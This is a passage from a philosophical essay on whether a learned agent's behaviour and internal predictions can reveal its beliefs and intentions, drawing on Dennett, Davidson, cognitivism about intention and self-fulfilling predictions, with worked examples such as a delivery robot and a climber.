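Then $P'(s)\,u'(a,s) = P(s)\,u(a,s)$, so every action has the same expected value as before. New evidence multiplies both sides by the same factor if the two people agree on how likely the evidence is in each kind of weather. Cora has Ben's credence and the desires this formula gives.

| | Ana | Ben | Cora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in rain | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
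| Value of getting wet | −9 | −3 | −3 |
| Value of carrying an umbrella in rain | −1 | −1 | −0.33 |
| Value of carrying an umbrella on a dry day | −1 | −1 | −7 |
| Average value of going without | −2.7 | −2.7 | −2.7 |
| Average value of taking the umbrella | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Choice after the barometer reading | leaves it | takes it | leaves it |

Cora's desires are strange, since she minds carrying an umbrella 21 times as much on dry days as on rainy ones. Under the principle of charity, we attribute the desires a person ought to have, so we would attribute Ana's beliefs and desires rather than Cora's. Betting tests of credence similarly assume that the prize is worth as much to the bettor in rain as in sunshine. These assumptions are reasonable for people, whose likes and dislikes we know fairly well, but we know much less about which desires would be strange for a trained network.

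Beliefs are easier to infer from behaviour when desires are fixed. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* simulates pedestrians in an area with 24 destinations, and some of them wrongly believe that certain places are closed. If a pedestrian stops going to a favourite place, the network can treat this as evidence that they believe it has closed, because the simulator keeps each pedestrian's preferences fixed. A real person might have stopped liking the place. The simulator also supplies the pedestrians' actual beliefs as training labels. The paper acknowledges that any finite stretch of behaviour fits many combinations of mental states.

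### What unlimited data leave open

Bellot and colleagues asked how far an observer can predict an agent's behaviour in one environment from its behaviour in another. They assume that the agent acts as if guided by a causal model, and that it chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to this model. They also assume that the observer can measure this utility, and that the model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the original environment, a condition they call "grounding". Assuming grounding is similar to applying the principle of charity, because it means attributing to the agent true beliefs about what it could have learned from experience.

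Their medical example shows what these assumptions leave open. In the training environment, treatment A helps 60% of patients and treatment B helps 40%. Blood pressure is under control in 40% of the patients, and among those patients A helps everyone and B helps half. Doctors now give everyone a second drug that controls blood pressure. The records don't show how the other 60% would respond to either treatment once their blood pressure is under control, so A might now help anywhere from 40% to 100% of all patients, and B anywhere from 20% to 80%. Among the models that fit the records perfectly, one predicts 80% for A and 20% for B, and another predicts 40% for A and 80% for B. The system could have learned either model, so an observer can't tell which treatment it will choose.

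If the observer knows nothing else about the patient, they can rule out a decision $d^*$ exactly when some other decision $d$ satisfies

$$P_d(z)\,\mathbb{E}_d[Y \mid z] \;>\; P_{d^*}(z)\,\mathbb{E}_{d^*}[Y \mid z] + 1 - P_{d^*}(z).$$

Here $z$ is the condition that the new environment imposes, such as controlled blood pressure. $P_d(z)$ is how often that condition occurred under decision $d$ in the old environment, and $\mathbb{E}_d[Y \mid z]$ is the average utility when it did, on a scale from 0 to 1. The left side is calculated as if $d$ fails in every case the data don't cover, and the right side as if $d^*$ succeeds in all of them. In the medical example, the observer can't rule out that the system would choose B, because 0.4 is less than $0.2 + 0.6$. If blood pressure had been under control in 90% of the patients, with the same success rates among them, the left side would be 0.9 and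 the right side 0.55, and the observer could rule it out.

More records from the same environment would not help, because the formula already uses the exact probabilities. Records from other environments can help, especially if someone has already imposed part of the new condition there. But if the agent learns only that some part of its environment will change, and not how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any decision.

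Even in the old environment, an agent's behaviour doesn't reveal all of its beliefs. One example is whether the agent believes that its decisions are fair, in the sense that a person would have done equally well in a different group. If people in their actual group have an average outcome of 0.7, the agent's behaviour is consistent with believing that the change of group would alter this by anything from −0.7 to 0.3. Bellot and colleagues prove that this range always includes zero and is always 1 wide. Behaviour alone therefore never shows that the agent considers its decisions unfair, or that it considers them nearly fair.

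These results also depend on knowing the agent's goal. If the observer assumes nothing about how that goal relates to the measured utility, they can infer nothing about the agent's choices in the new environment. Partial knowledge gives weaker limits. In the medical example, A's expected advantage over B is at least −0.4 if the observer knows the utility. If the system uses its own measure of health, which agrees with the doctors' measure in at least 90% of the cases they count as healthy, the lower limit falls to −0.64.

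### Agents that take requests

Richens and colleagues avoid the umbrella problem by choosing the agent's goal themselves. When they ask it to make a gate open either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times, both outcomes fulfil the request, so a competent agent's only reason to prefer one is that it is more likely. Behaviour alone would not be enough to work out either an agent's goal or a model of its environment. Richens and colleagues work out the model from the behaviour and the goal, while researchers in the neighbouring field of inverse reinforcement learning work out the goal from the behaviour and a model.

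The theorem requires an environment with finitely many states and fixed probabilities, in which the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent must see the current state, must not choose at random, and must come within a fixed proportion of the best possible success rate on every goal up to a certain length. It needn't have consistent preferences. Richens and colleagues tested their method on agents in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's requirement on success rates. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and grew more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

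Richens and colleagues' theorem differs from Leonard Savage's classic theorem, which showed that anyone with sufficiently consistent preferences acts as if they had certain credences and utilities. They point out that an observer might be able to fit credences and utilities even to an agent that acts purely at random and has learned nothing. Their own theorem recovers the environment's true probabilities, so it applies only to agents whose policies reflect them.

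The theorem gives no guarantee for short-sighted agents, because an agent can succeed at immediate goals without knowing the probabilities. Suppose two levers are equally likely to open a gate on the next step. The agent does equally well pulling either one, whether they work 1% of the time or 99%. If one lever is more likely to work, the agent needs to pull that one, but we can't tell from its choice how often the lever works. A short-sighted agent might still know this. The theorem also doesn't apply to the delivery robot, because the robot has a single task and does not take requests.

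*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, with a weaker guarantee. One example is a gate that opens half the time and an agent that handles chains of 51 sub-goals with a failure rate of 0.4. The agent's choices reveal the gate's probability of opening to within about 0.13 if the agent never randomises, but only to within about 0.28 if it may. The method gives no guarantee once the failure rate reaches one half, because the agent could then choose between the alternatives by tossing a coin.

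In the extension to hidden states, the observer's requests concern the true state of the environment, so the agent may fulfil a request without being able to tell that it has. If the requests concerned only what the agent can observe, it could succeed without knowing the hidden probabilities. But observers often want to attribute beliefs about things the agent can't see, such as an obstruction further down the corridor.

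For an interpretivist, an agent that meets the theorem's conditions is a good candidate for having beliefs. If its choices across dozens of requests are all consistent with the gate opening half the time, on this view it believes that the gate opens half the time, even if no part of its network represents that probability. Anyone who thinks a belief is an inner state would want more evidence.

### Whether an internal reading can choose

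Dennett thinks it is beyond doubt that attributing beliefs picks out a real pattern in behaviour. He treats it as a separate claim that a matching pattern inside the brain produces the one in behaviour. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are sentence-like structures in the brain, and Dennett expects some loose version of this idea to prove correct. He reasons that the brain is finite and a system's complexity tends to increase very rapidly as its range of behaviour grows, so the brain must represent things compactly. But he regards even the loose version as a hypothesis, and people could still have beliefs if it were false. He also says that an internal feature counts as a representation only because of its role in regulating behaviour. A probe's output is therefore not grounds for rejecting the best interpretation of what an agent does.

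Evidence about how an agent works inside can still help an observer find the interpretation that fits its behaviour. The two models of the medical system differ in what they predict it will do once patients take the second drug. If researchers could find out from the system's network how it would compare the treatments in that situation, they could choose between the models before anyone took the drug. Interpretivists can accept this evidence, because an interpretation has to fit everything the agent would do, not only what observers have seen. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made a related point in a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), jbkjr's summary of Dennett's view. He wrote that the intentional stance's past success in predicting a system's behaviour doesn't explain why it should work in new circumstances. jbkjr agreed that an explanation would need further assumptions,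 for example about how the system works inside.

Ana and Cora are a harder case, because they would make the same choices whatever they learned about the weather. Davidson might say that 0.3 and 0.9 measure the same state of mind on different scales. But suppose engineers build one robot with Ana's credences and desires and another with Cora's, and each robot's network stores credences separately from desires. The engineers then edit both networks so that carrying an umbrella has a disutility of 1 in any weather. The first robot behaves as before, but the second now has Ben's beliefs and desires and takes the umbrella after the barometer reading. The robots were already different before the edit, and someone who could read their networks would have known. An interpretivist can accommodate this by counting what a robot would do after such an edit as part of its behaviour, but then the inside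 of the network matters a great deal to what the robot believes.

A network may also have no separate credence for rain. Reward training could leave it with only the number 2.7, the average penalty for going out without an umbrella. That number fits several credences, much as a single action value can fit several expected futures. A probe that output 0.3 for rain would then add a distinction that isn't there, and the interpretivist would be right that there is no further fact about which credence the network has.

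Researchers can test for a separate credence by combining behavioural evidence with a probe's output. Suppose they train a delivery robot in buildings where the right corridor varies in length, with a penalty of 10 for a failed delivery and 0.1 for each extra metre. The trained robot accepts detours of up to 90 metres to avoid the left corridor. If it weighs failure against distance as its designers intended, it is acting on a credence of 0.9 that the left corridor is blocked. But a probe for that credence outputs 0.3. Either the probe's output is wrong, or the robot gives failure three times as much weight as its designers intended.

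The researchers could then alter the activity that the probe reads until the probe's output falls to 0.1. If the robot has a credence of 0.3 and counts a failure as a loss of 30, its longest acceptable detour should shrink from 90 metres to 30. Richens and colleagues warn that such interventions risk circular reasoning, because expecting an agent to respond consistently to changes in its model is close to assuming that it has a model. However, the robot might still accept a detour of 90 metres, in which case the researchers would have no reason to treat the probe's original output of 0.3 as the robot's belief.

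## Whether intending is believing that one will act

A man who says he will stop for bread on the way home tells his listener both what will happen and what he intends. According to cognitivism about intention, these are not separate pieces of information, because intending to do something is, or includes, believing that one will do it. If cognitivism is true, there is considerable philosophical support for reading a learned agent's predictions of its own actions as intentions.

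Cognitivism has a weaker and a stronger form. In the weaker form, intending to stop for bread requires believing that you will stop, along with something else, such as wanting to stop. In the stronger form, the intention is the belief. The intention reading identifies an agent's intention with its predicted distribution, so it needs something like the stronger form. If only the weaker form is true, a prediction could be part of an intention or a sign of one, but not the whole of it.

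### From Anscombe to strong cognitivism

Someone who writes their name with their eyes shut knows what they are writing without looking. Anscombe called this knowledge without observation, and she meant that it doesn't rest on inference either. In 1958, Stuart Hampshire and H. L. A. Hart made the related claim that a person who has decided to do something is certain about what they will do, and that this certainty rests on reasons for acting, not on evidence.

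Anscombe may not have thought that an intention is a belief. On her account, if someone fails to do what they intend, and not because they were wrong about how to do it, the mistake is in what they did, not in what they judged.

Paul Grice observed in 1971 that it is odd to say "I intend to do it, but I might not", which suggests that intending includes being sure. But he also saw that if deciding is forming a belief, it looks like "licensed wishful thinking", because someone who has just decided to go for a run tomorrow had no good evidence a minute ago that they would. Grice's solution was that people infer what they will do from the state of their will and what they know of their abilities. Since the belief is inferred from the state of will, it can't be part of that state.

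Later cognitivists again held that intending involves believing that one will act, but they disagreed about what distinguishes this belief from an ordinary prediction. Gilbert Harman first said that it is the conclusion of practical reasoning, which is reasoning about what to do, and later that it has the power to guide action. David Velleman proposed that intentions are expectations that bring about their own fulfilment, because people want to know what they are doing and therefore tend to do what they expect. Michael Bratman objected that this desire would give people just as strong a motive to trip over a step that they expect to trip over. Kieran Setiya requires less belief than the others do. In a passage quoted in Sinhababu's *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (2013), he requires only that someone doing something intentionally believes that he is doing it or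 "is more confident of this than he ...", or is doing it by doing other things that meet this condition. Sinhababu himself thinks that ordinary desires and beliefs are enough to explain intention.

The boldest version is what Marušić and Schwenkler call strong cognitivism in *Intending is Believing*. They hold that to intend to do something is simply to believe, on the basis of practical reasoning, that one will do it. On this view, both of Anscombe's students believe that they are going to fail the exam, but only the one who wants to annoy their parents intends to fail, because only that student's belief is based on practical reasoning.

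In *Intending*, Davidson (1978) gives an apparent counterexample, in which someone intends to build a squirrel house without having decided to or reasoned about it. Marušić and Schwenkler reply that the reasoning need not be conscious. It is enough that someone who asks "Why are you going to do that?" is asking for the point of doing it, not for evidence that it will happen. That seems fair, since people rarely deliberate about everyday things they intend to do, such as buying bread.

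### The argument from planning

The best argument that intending is believing one will act starts from how people plan around their intentions. In an example from Marušić and Schwenkler, Petra intends to be in Paris in February, so she arranges to meet friends there and books a bicycle tour to Versailles. These arrangements make sense if she believes she will be in Paris, but would be puzzling if she considered it an open question. Wanting to be in Paris, however badly, wouldn't commit her to either of them. Petra treats her trip as a settled fact, like the date of Easter, and the simplest explanation is that she believes it will happen.

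If intending is believing that one will act, that also explains why "I intend to go to Paris, but I won't" sounds incoherent. The speaker would believe both that she will go and that she won't.

The way people answer questions about their own future actions also supports this view. Suppose a friend asks Daniel whether he will be at a wedding, because she hopes to share a hotel room. Daniel thinks about the cost and whether he would enjoy it, and doesn't look up how many weddings he has attended. If deciding to go is coming to believe that he will go, that would explain why he can answer a question about what will happen by thinking about what to do.

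Marušić and Schwenkler present all this as an inference to the best explanation, and they accept that other explanations are possible. Bratman's is that a rational person's intentions must be consistent with their beliefs, even though intending is not a kind of believing. On his view, someone who says "I intend to, but I won't" has a plan that conflicts with a belief, and need not have two conflicting beliefs.

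Marušić and Schwenkler reply that this consistency requirement presupposes cognitivism. A person can rationally imagine rain while believing the day is sunny, because imagining doesn't aim at truth. If intentions have to be consistent with beliefs, they argue, intentions must aim at truth, as beliefs do. But a shopping list is faulty if it includes something the shopper knows the shop doesn't sell, even though the list isn't a prediction. Plans have to fit the facts because otherwise nobody can carry them out. So the incoherent sentence shows only that a rational person who intends to act doesn't believe they won't. They might still have no view about whether they will.

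### Ten carbon copies and a forgotten bookshop

Donald Davidson described a man who presses hard as he writes, meaning to make ten carbon copies, but doesn't know whether he is succeeding. If ten legible copies come out, he made them intentionally. He seems to have intended to make ten copies without believing that he would.

Harman and Velleman suggest that people in such cases intend only to try, and believe that they are trying. But if only six copies come out, Davidson's man hasn't done everything he intended, as he would have if he had intended only to try. Some followers of Anscombe say instead that the man does know that he is making ten copies, because a person can be making something that they never finish. This is reasonable for copying that has already begun, but it helps less with someone who intends to make the copies next week and doubts that they will come out.

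In Bratman's example, he intends to stop at a bookshop on his way home, but knows that once he is on his bicycle he tends to go onto autopilot and ride past. So he doesn't believe that he will stop. Marušić and Schwenkler reply that his intention contains an unstated condition. He intends to stop provided that his attention doesn't lapse, and he believes that he will stop on that condition. On their view, if Petra fears an airline strike, she likewise intends to fly if there is no strike, and believes that she will fly on that condition.

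Suppose the cyclist remembers the bookshop on 30% of his rides, and stops on 98% of those rides. The probability that he will stop is $0.3 \times 0.98$, or about 0.29, while the probability that he will stop if he remembers is 0.98. The second probability is a much better guide to how firmly he intends to stop, so it is the better one to use when inferring intentions from probabilities.

But the conditions can also make the belief empty. Marušić and Schwenkler say that a basketball player who intends to make a free throw has that intention on the condition that he doesn't shoot it wrongly. Even someone who has never held a basketball could believe that they will make a shot if they don't shoot it wrongly. A belief like that gives nobody a reason to plan on an extra point. Marušić and Schwenkler accept that Petra won't book a hotel she can't cancel while she is worried about a strike. But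 if so, their argument from planning supports identifying intention with belief only when people are nearly sure that they will succeed, and the copier and the cyclist are not that sure.

The treatment also depends on which failures count as conditions. If "unless I change my mind" counted as one, everybody would intend, with a probability of nearly 1, everything they are inclined to do. Marušić and Schwenkler treat an expected change of mind as weakness in the intention, and an expected lapse of attention as a condition on it. This distinction is sensible, but drawing it takes more than probabilities.

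### Intention as a matter of degree

Another response to the carbon copier is to require something weaker than belief. David Pears thought that intending to do something requires only some credence that one will do it, since people can intend to climb Mount Everest while thinking it extremely difficult. *The Limits of Partial Doxasticism* (Alonso 2020) considers how much credence might be required. If the threshold is 0.5, there are still counterexamples, because a rescuer with no view about whether she will succeed can still intend to save someone. If it is just above zero, a climber with a credence of 0.3 that she will reach the summit may count as intending to reach it. But her credence that she won't is 0.7, which on some views is enough for outright belief. She could then say "I intend to, but I won't" without any confusion, and cognitivism would no longer explain why that sentence sounds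 incoherent.

The argument from planning is also weaker. In Alonso's example, someone intends to visit New York at the weekend but has a credence of only 0.4 that he will be there. He could plan to have dinner there with an old friend, or to repair his garage door at home. Suppose the dinner is worth 100 to him and the repair 20. Planning the dinner has an expected value of $0.4 \times 100 = 40$, and planning the repair $0.6 \times 20 = 12$, so he should plan the dinner. If the dinner is worth only 25, its expected value falls to 10 and he should plan the repair. His credence alone therefore doesn't determine which assumption to plan on. An ordinary intention spares him the calculation, because he treats it as settled that he is going to New York and leaves the repair for another time. Alonso concludes that a credence cannot be the fixed point that further planning needs, and he seems right.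 People can plan for several possibilities at once, but they do that when they haven't settled something.

All of this concerns how much belief an intention requires, but the intention reading also makes the intention itself a matter of degree. The philosopher Richard Holton argues that intentions can be partial. Suppose someone with overdue library books packs both the books and a laptop, planning to return the books if there is time and to renew them online if there isn't. On Holton's view, each plan is a partial intention, because each is one of two ways of achieving the same end. According to a review of his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks that intending to do something entails at most a partial belief that one will succeed if one tries.

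This supports the intention reading less than it seems to. The plan to return the books is partial because the person also has another plan, and it would be partial whether the chance of returning them was 0.9 or 0.1. The example may not require partial intentions at all. The person could have one full intention, to return the books or renew them, and leave open which to do.

McGinn's *Degrees of Intention* describes a stubborn intuition that intention has no degrees. It is hard to say what it would be to decide only slightly to go swimming. Marušić and Schwenkler disagree. In their example, Annie intends to go to a party but may end up watching Netflix, so her intention is weak. They identify this weak intention with a weak belief, but not with a credence, or subjective probability, because a weak belief can be true or false and not just accurate or inaccurate.

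### What 0.8 for "left" could mean

The delivery robot's predicted distribution gives a probability of 0.8 to "I will enter the left corridor". Very different robots could give it the same probability, so even if intentions come in degrees, 0.8 may not amount to a fairly strong intention to go left.

| Why the robot goes left 80% of the time | What it intends as it approaches | What would change the 0.8 |
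|---|---|---|
| It settles on a corridor early, and on 80% of days it settles on the left | Left on some days, right on others | Finding out what it has settled on, which moves the number close to 0 or 1 |
| It chooses at random when it arrives | Neither corridor | Nothing before the random draw |
| It always aims left, but its steering fails one time in five | Left | Repairing the steering, which moves the number to 1 |
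| It leans left, but on one day in five something small puts it off | Left, weakly | Removing the small distractions, which moves the number to 1 |

In the first row, 0.8 expresses uncertainty about an intention that already exists. In the second, it describes what game theorists call a mixed strategy, in which an agent fixes the probabilities and leaves the choice to chance. Like the basketball player's aim, the faulty steering is no reason to doubt how firmly the robot intends to go left. Only the robot in the last row has a weak intention. Without the distractions it would go left every day, with a probability of 1, but its intention would still be weak because a small inducement would still make it turn right. The probability measures how reliably the robot ends up in the left corridor, whereas the firmness of its intention depends on what it would take to divert it.

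### Expecting to do what one doesn't intend

The intention reading also has to account for people who expect to do things they don't intend to do. A poor sleeper may be 90% sure that she will lie awake tonight without intending to. Cognitivists have a good answer, which is that her belief rests on evidence about her past nights, not on any reason for lying awake. Schwenkler, in *Intention as Belief*, says the same about a person who expects to forget to stop at the bookshop. That belief is an estimate of what will happen, so it isn't an intention to ride past.

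Temptation is a harder case because people give in to it intentionally. Suppose a smoker has resolved not to smoke at a party, but thinks there is an 80% chance that she will. According to the intention reading, her intention to smoke has degree 0.8 and her intention to abstain has degree 0.2. Yet she plans to prevent the action she supposedly intends more, by leaving her cigarettes at home and asking her friends not to offer her any.

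Marušić and Schwenkler can say that her expectation of smoking rests on evidence and so isn't an intention, which seems correct. But they also hold that someone who thinks she may give in has only a weak intention to resist, and that predicting one's own free choices from evidence is a form of what Jean-Paul Sartre called bad faith. These views are too severe. According to the review of Holton's book, he defines a resolution as an intention designed to stand firm against temptations that the person expects. If the smoker expected no temptation, she wouldn't need a resolution. And if she has failed at the last ten parties, it would be foolish to ignore them in her forecast, which is also her reason for leaving the cigarettes at home.

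Some people's practical reasoning may even lead them to believe that they will do something they don't intend to do. Sarah Paul gives the example of Anna Karenina, who reflects on what her affair is doing to her children and her reputation, and decides to end it. Anyone who knew how she felt would see that she won't try. Clark argues in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief* that intending to do something entails believing that one will do it, but that the belief is no part of the intention. He compares the intention to a planet, which must orbit a star to be a planet, and the belief to the star, which is not part of the planet.

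Schwenkler replies that a woman in Anna's position doesn't fully believe that she will end the affair, and that her belief is as weak as her intention. She may say that she will end it, even to herself, but then she buys tickets for a weekend away with her lover. This is plausible about Anna, but it changes what it means to say that intending is believing that one will act. If a strong belief that one will act requires being committed to acting even when it becomes hard, then the belief includes much of what seemed to distinguish intentions from beliefs. A probability that merely fits the evidence about what an agent will do is not a belief of that kind.

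### Deciding as a kind of forecasting

Strong cognitivists distinguish intentions from forecasts by appealing to practical reasoning. In *Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason*, Ratoff (2023) tries to do without that appeal. He argues that practical reasoning is a kind of theoretical reasoning, in which people work out what they will do from evidence alone.

Ratoff's example is a man who intends to eat a burrito for lunch. On Ratoff's account, the man first predicts that he will eat one, using a lifetime of evidence about what he tends to pursue. He then asks what would most likely cause this, and infers that he will walk to the food truck, buy a burrito and bite into it. The inference continues unconsciously until it reaches predictions about how his muscles are about to contract, and those predictions make them contract. Planning is therefore reasoning backwards from a predicted effect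 to its causes. Ratoff points out that this resembles a neuroscientific theory that all the brain does is make predictions and correct them, although not everyone who works on that theory thinks it reduces practical reasoning to prediction.

This seems to be what the intention reading needs, because it makes intentions and forecasts rest on the same kind of evidence. But Ratoff still has to explain why the poor sleeper doesn't intend to lie awake. He can't say that her belief has the wrong grounds, so he looks to its content. One suggestion is that an intention is a prediction that represents itself as the cause of the action. Bratman's counterexample is an actor who believes that he will stumble over his lines because of this very belief, but doesn't intend to stumble. Ratoff therefore adds that to intend to do something is to believe that one will do it intentionally, as a result of this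 very belief putting rational pressure on one to do so. That pressure works by making one plan, and the actor needs no plan to stumble.

Even on the most radical version of cognitivism, then, an intention to enter the left corridor must be a belief about itself and how it will lead to the action, not just the belief "I will enter the left corridor." An agent could predict its own path perfectly without representing how its predictions lead to its actions.

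Ratoff's theory also has trouble with testimony. Suppose a reliable seer tells a man that he will murder his father, and will do it in just the way Ratoff's definition requires. If the man believes the seer, he seems to have acquired an intention to murder his father merely by being told that he will. Ratoff replies that the man can't rationally believe this, because all his evidence is that people act for ends or as means to ends. Nobody kills their father as an end in itself, and an intention to do it as a means would have to come from some further end, not from a seer. But people do look after their own health for its own sake. If the seer prophesied that instead, Ratoff's theory would apparently allow the man to acquire the intention from testimony alone.

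A further problem arises when someone faces two equally good routes and has no more evidence that they will take one than the other. A person who reasoned only from evidence would have to suspend judgement, and would never set off. Ratoff leaves the full discussion for another paper, but suggests that the evidence is never perfectly balanced. Yet even if it favours the left route by 51 to 49, that is a poor reason to believe that one will go left. People in this position pick a route without waiting for a better reason, and from then on they can be almost certain which way they will go.

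### Which predictions could be intentions

The smoker's case refutes the claim that every predicted distribution over an own-action concept is an intention. But an agent's prediction that it will do something could still be an intention if the prediction results from the agent's choosing to do that thing, and if the agent makes its other plans on the assumption that it will. The probability should then be high, at least if nothing gets in the way. The cyclist's 0.98 meets this standard. The smoker's forecast doesn't, because it comes from her record at parties. Nor does the 0.8 of a robot that chooses at random, because the robot hasn't chosen yet.

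On this restricted reading, an agent either intends something or doesn't, and the probability is its confidence that it will carry the intention out. Whether a prediction counts as an intention depends mostly on where it comes from and how the agent uses it, and the probability shows neither. It is therefore hard to see why the prediction should be the intention rather than something that normally accompanies it. The carbon copier example supports this doubt, since he has a definite intention to make the copies but is unsure whether he will succeed.

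The safer form of the reading treats the prediction as evidence of an intention. If Setiya is right that intending to do something makes a person more confident that they will do it, the change in an agent's prediction is more informative than its level. When the traveller picks the left route, the predicted probability of going left jumps from about 0.5 to nearly 1, although they have learned nothing new about either route. A forecast of rain shouldn't jump like that unless the forecaster has received new information about the weather or has just finished a long calculation.

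## Predictions that help bring about what they predict

A weather forecast has no effect on the weather, but people's predictions about themselves can affect what they do. A runner who expects to finish a race may keep going partly for that reason. Let $p$ be the probability that an agent gives to some future action of its own, and let $f(p)$ be the chance that it will act when it predicts $p$. The prediction is accurate if

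$$p = f(p).$$

A value of $p$ that satisfies this equation is a fixed point of $f$. For rain, $f$ is constant. If the chance of rain is 0.3 whatever the forecaster announces, 0.3 is the only accurate forecast, and evidence about the weather is enough to find it. When $f$ isn't constant, there can be several accurate predictions or none.

### Several accurate predictions, or none

*Intention as Faith* (Langton, 2004) starts from William James's example of a climber in the Alps who can escape only by a dangerous leap. The climber has no evidence that he can make it. If he is confident, his confidence steadies his feet and he lands safely, but if he doubts himself, he hesitates until he is exhausted, and falls.

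Suppose his chance of landing is 0.05 when his confidence is 0.3 or lower, 0.95 when it is 0.7 or higher, and rises steadily in between. Then 0.05 and 0.95 are both accurate predictions. The climber could know exactly how his confidence affects his legs and still have no evidence for predicting one rather than the other. (A prediction of 0.5 is also accurate, but precariously so. At 0.55 his chance is 0.61, and if he keeps correcting his prediction to match his chance, it climbs to 0.75 and then 0.95. From 0.45 it sinks to 0.05.)

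A contrary agent does the opposite of what it predicts. It acts for certain if $p$ is below 0.5 and otherwise refrains, so $f(p)$ is always 0 or 1. An accurate prediction would have to be 0 or 1, but $f(0) = 1$ and $f(1) = 0$, so no prediction is accurate. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) proposes that a free agent may sometimes be unpredictable to someone with full information about it, even if it never chooses at random. The contrary agent is unpredictable in this way only to itself, or to someone whose predictions it adopts. An observer who doesn't share their prediction with the agent can see that it predicts 0.9 and be certain that it won't act.

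The contrary agent has no fixed point because its $f$ jumps. If $f$ is continuous, there must be at least one. $f(p)$ can't be below $p$ at $p = 0$ or above it at $p = 1$, so the two must be equal at some $p$ from 0 to 1. For example, a mildly contrary person with $f(p) = 0.9 - 0.5p$ can accurately predict 0.6. If she starts at 0 and keeps correcting herself, she moves to 0.9, 0.45 and 0.675, and eventually settles at 0.6. But an agent won't necessarily reach a fixed point that exists. With $f(p) = 1 - p$, the accurate prediction is 0.5, but someone who starts at 0.9 and corrects herself in the same way will alternate between 0.1 and 0.9 forever.

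### Epistemic freedom

David Velleman identifies intentions with self-fulfilling expectations. He calls an agent epistemically free if it could affirm any of several incompatible predictions and be right whichever it chose, and he thinks such cases explain why people feel free. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* (Fernandes 2016) gives the example of Tamsin, who is deciding whether to go to bed or stay up reading. She has some motivation to do each, and on Velleman's account she also wants to know what she is doing, which inclines her to do whatever she expects to do. Expecting to read may therefore be enough to make her read, and the same is true of going to bed.

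In an example that Velleman adapts from Anscombe, a doctor tells a nurse where the nurse will take a patient. Even if the doctor's evidence proves that the patient is going to the operating theatre, he would also have been right to name a different room, because the nurse would then have taken the patient there. Velleman concludes that the doctor may contradict what all his evidence proves.

This freedom requires $f$ to vary with the prediction. If Tamsin is so tired that she will go to bed whatever she expects, only one prediction can be accurate. Fernandes points out that, on Velleman's account, people therefore can't decide to do what they are already strongly motivated to do. Velleman accepts this, but the result is strange, since a tired person seems able to decide to go to bed.

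Fernandes's main objection concerns justification. Tamsin's evidence that she will read is that she believes it and knows that the belief tends to fulfil itself, so she has no such evidence until she forms the belief. The belief is therefore at most justified afterwards, and Velleman still has to explain how she can choose which belief to form. Fernandes instead holds that Tamsin feels free partly because she doesn't yet know what she will decide.

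Langton objects that Velleman turns intention into something like the climber's faith. Holton (2009), in *Velleman on Intention*, divides this objection into two worries. If a closed box contains a card that has whatever colour you believe it has, it is hard to see how you could start believing that it is red. Even if you could, it might be wrong to do so, because a belief should fit the world, and here the world would have to fit the belief. Langton also argues that Velleman's theory implies that people are wrong about their own motives. A man who puts butter in his basket would deny that he is doing it in order to know what he is doing, but according to the theory that is part of the reason.

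Marušić and Schwenkler answer the worry about fit by borrowing Velleman's distinction between accepting a claim in order to match the facts and accepting it in order to make it true. On their view, an intention is a belief of the second kind, and it is rational because making it true seems worthwhile. This is a reasonable defence of calling intentions beliefs, but it gives the intention reading little support. The climber's evidence allows him to predict either 0.05 or 0.95, and he has reason to settle on 0.95 because he wants to live, but wanting an outcome gives a forecaster no reason to predict it.

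Some self-fulfilling predictions are not intentions, as Bratman's example of the stumbling actor showed. Velleman can exclude such cases, including Holton's insomniac who lies awake because he expects to, by requiring that the prediction be motivated by a desire for it to come true. But if that is required, a probability and its effect on behaviour aren't enough to identify an intention.

### Whether deciding leaves room for predicting

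Some philosophers deny that an agent can predict an action at all while deciding whether to do it. Wolfgang Spohn argued for this view, and Levi (2007) also defends it in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes a weak version, on which a deciding agent can't be certain which option it will choose, from a strong one, on which it can't assign its options any probabilities. If the strong version is true, a predicted distribution over an agent's options can't be the agent's own credence while it is choosing, whatever a probe outputs.

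The main argument for the strong version uses bets. Suppose reading is worth 10 to Tamsin and going to bed is worth 6. Someone offers her a bet that costs 10 and pays 15 if she goes to bed. She should take it and go to bed, since she would get $6 + 5 = 11$. If the bet costs 4 and pays 6, going to bed would get her only $6 + 2 = 8$, so she should refuse it and read. Both bets offer the same odds, so her willingness to bet depends on how much she would gain and not on the odds. She therefore has no betting rate for going to bed, and if a credence is a betting rate, she has no credence either.

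The weak premise is that a credence is a betting rate. Rabinowicz accepts that these bets can't measure Tamsin's credence, because offering her one changes what she is likely to do. But she could still have had a credence before the offer, just as a drop of water has a temperature before a hot thermometer warms it.

Rabinowicz describes a bet that would avoid the problem. Tamsin agrees on a price for a bet that pays 15 if she goes to bed, without any idea whether the other party will make her buy it or sell it. If her credence that she will go to bed is 0.6, the bet is worth 9 to her. At a price of 10 she might have to buy it for more than it is worth, and at 8 she might have to sell it for less, so a cautious person would accept only 9. Since she doesn't know which side she will be on, the bet gives her no incentive to go to bed or to stay up. Rabinowicz concedes that people are rarely so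 completely uncertain, so her credence might exist even if no one can measure it.

Levi's own argument goes further. If Tamsin prefers reading, she can choose to read and bet on reading together, so she should pay any price up to the full prize for that bet. Her betting rate for reading is then 1. If that is also her credence, she is certain that she will read, and going to bed is no longer an open option. The same would be true of any rational agent, so principles of rational choice would have no options to rule out. Levi therefore rejects credences about one's own options. But he says that his argument has always depended on equating credences with betting rates, and that without this assumption Tamsin can coherently have such credences, though he thinks they would be useless to her in deciding.

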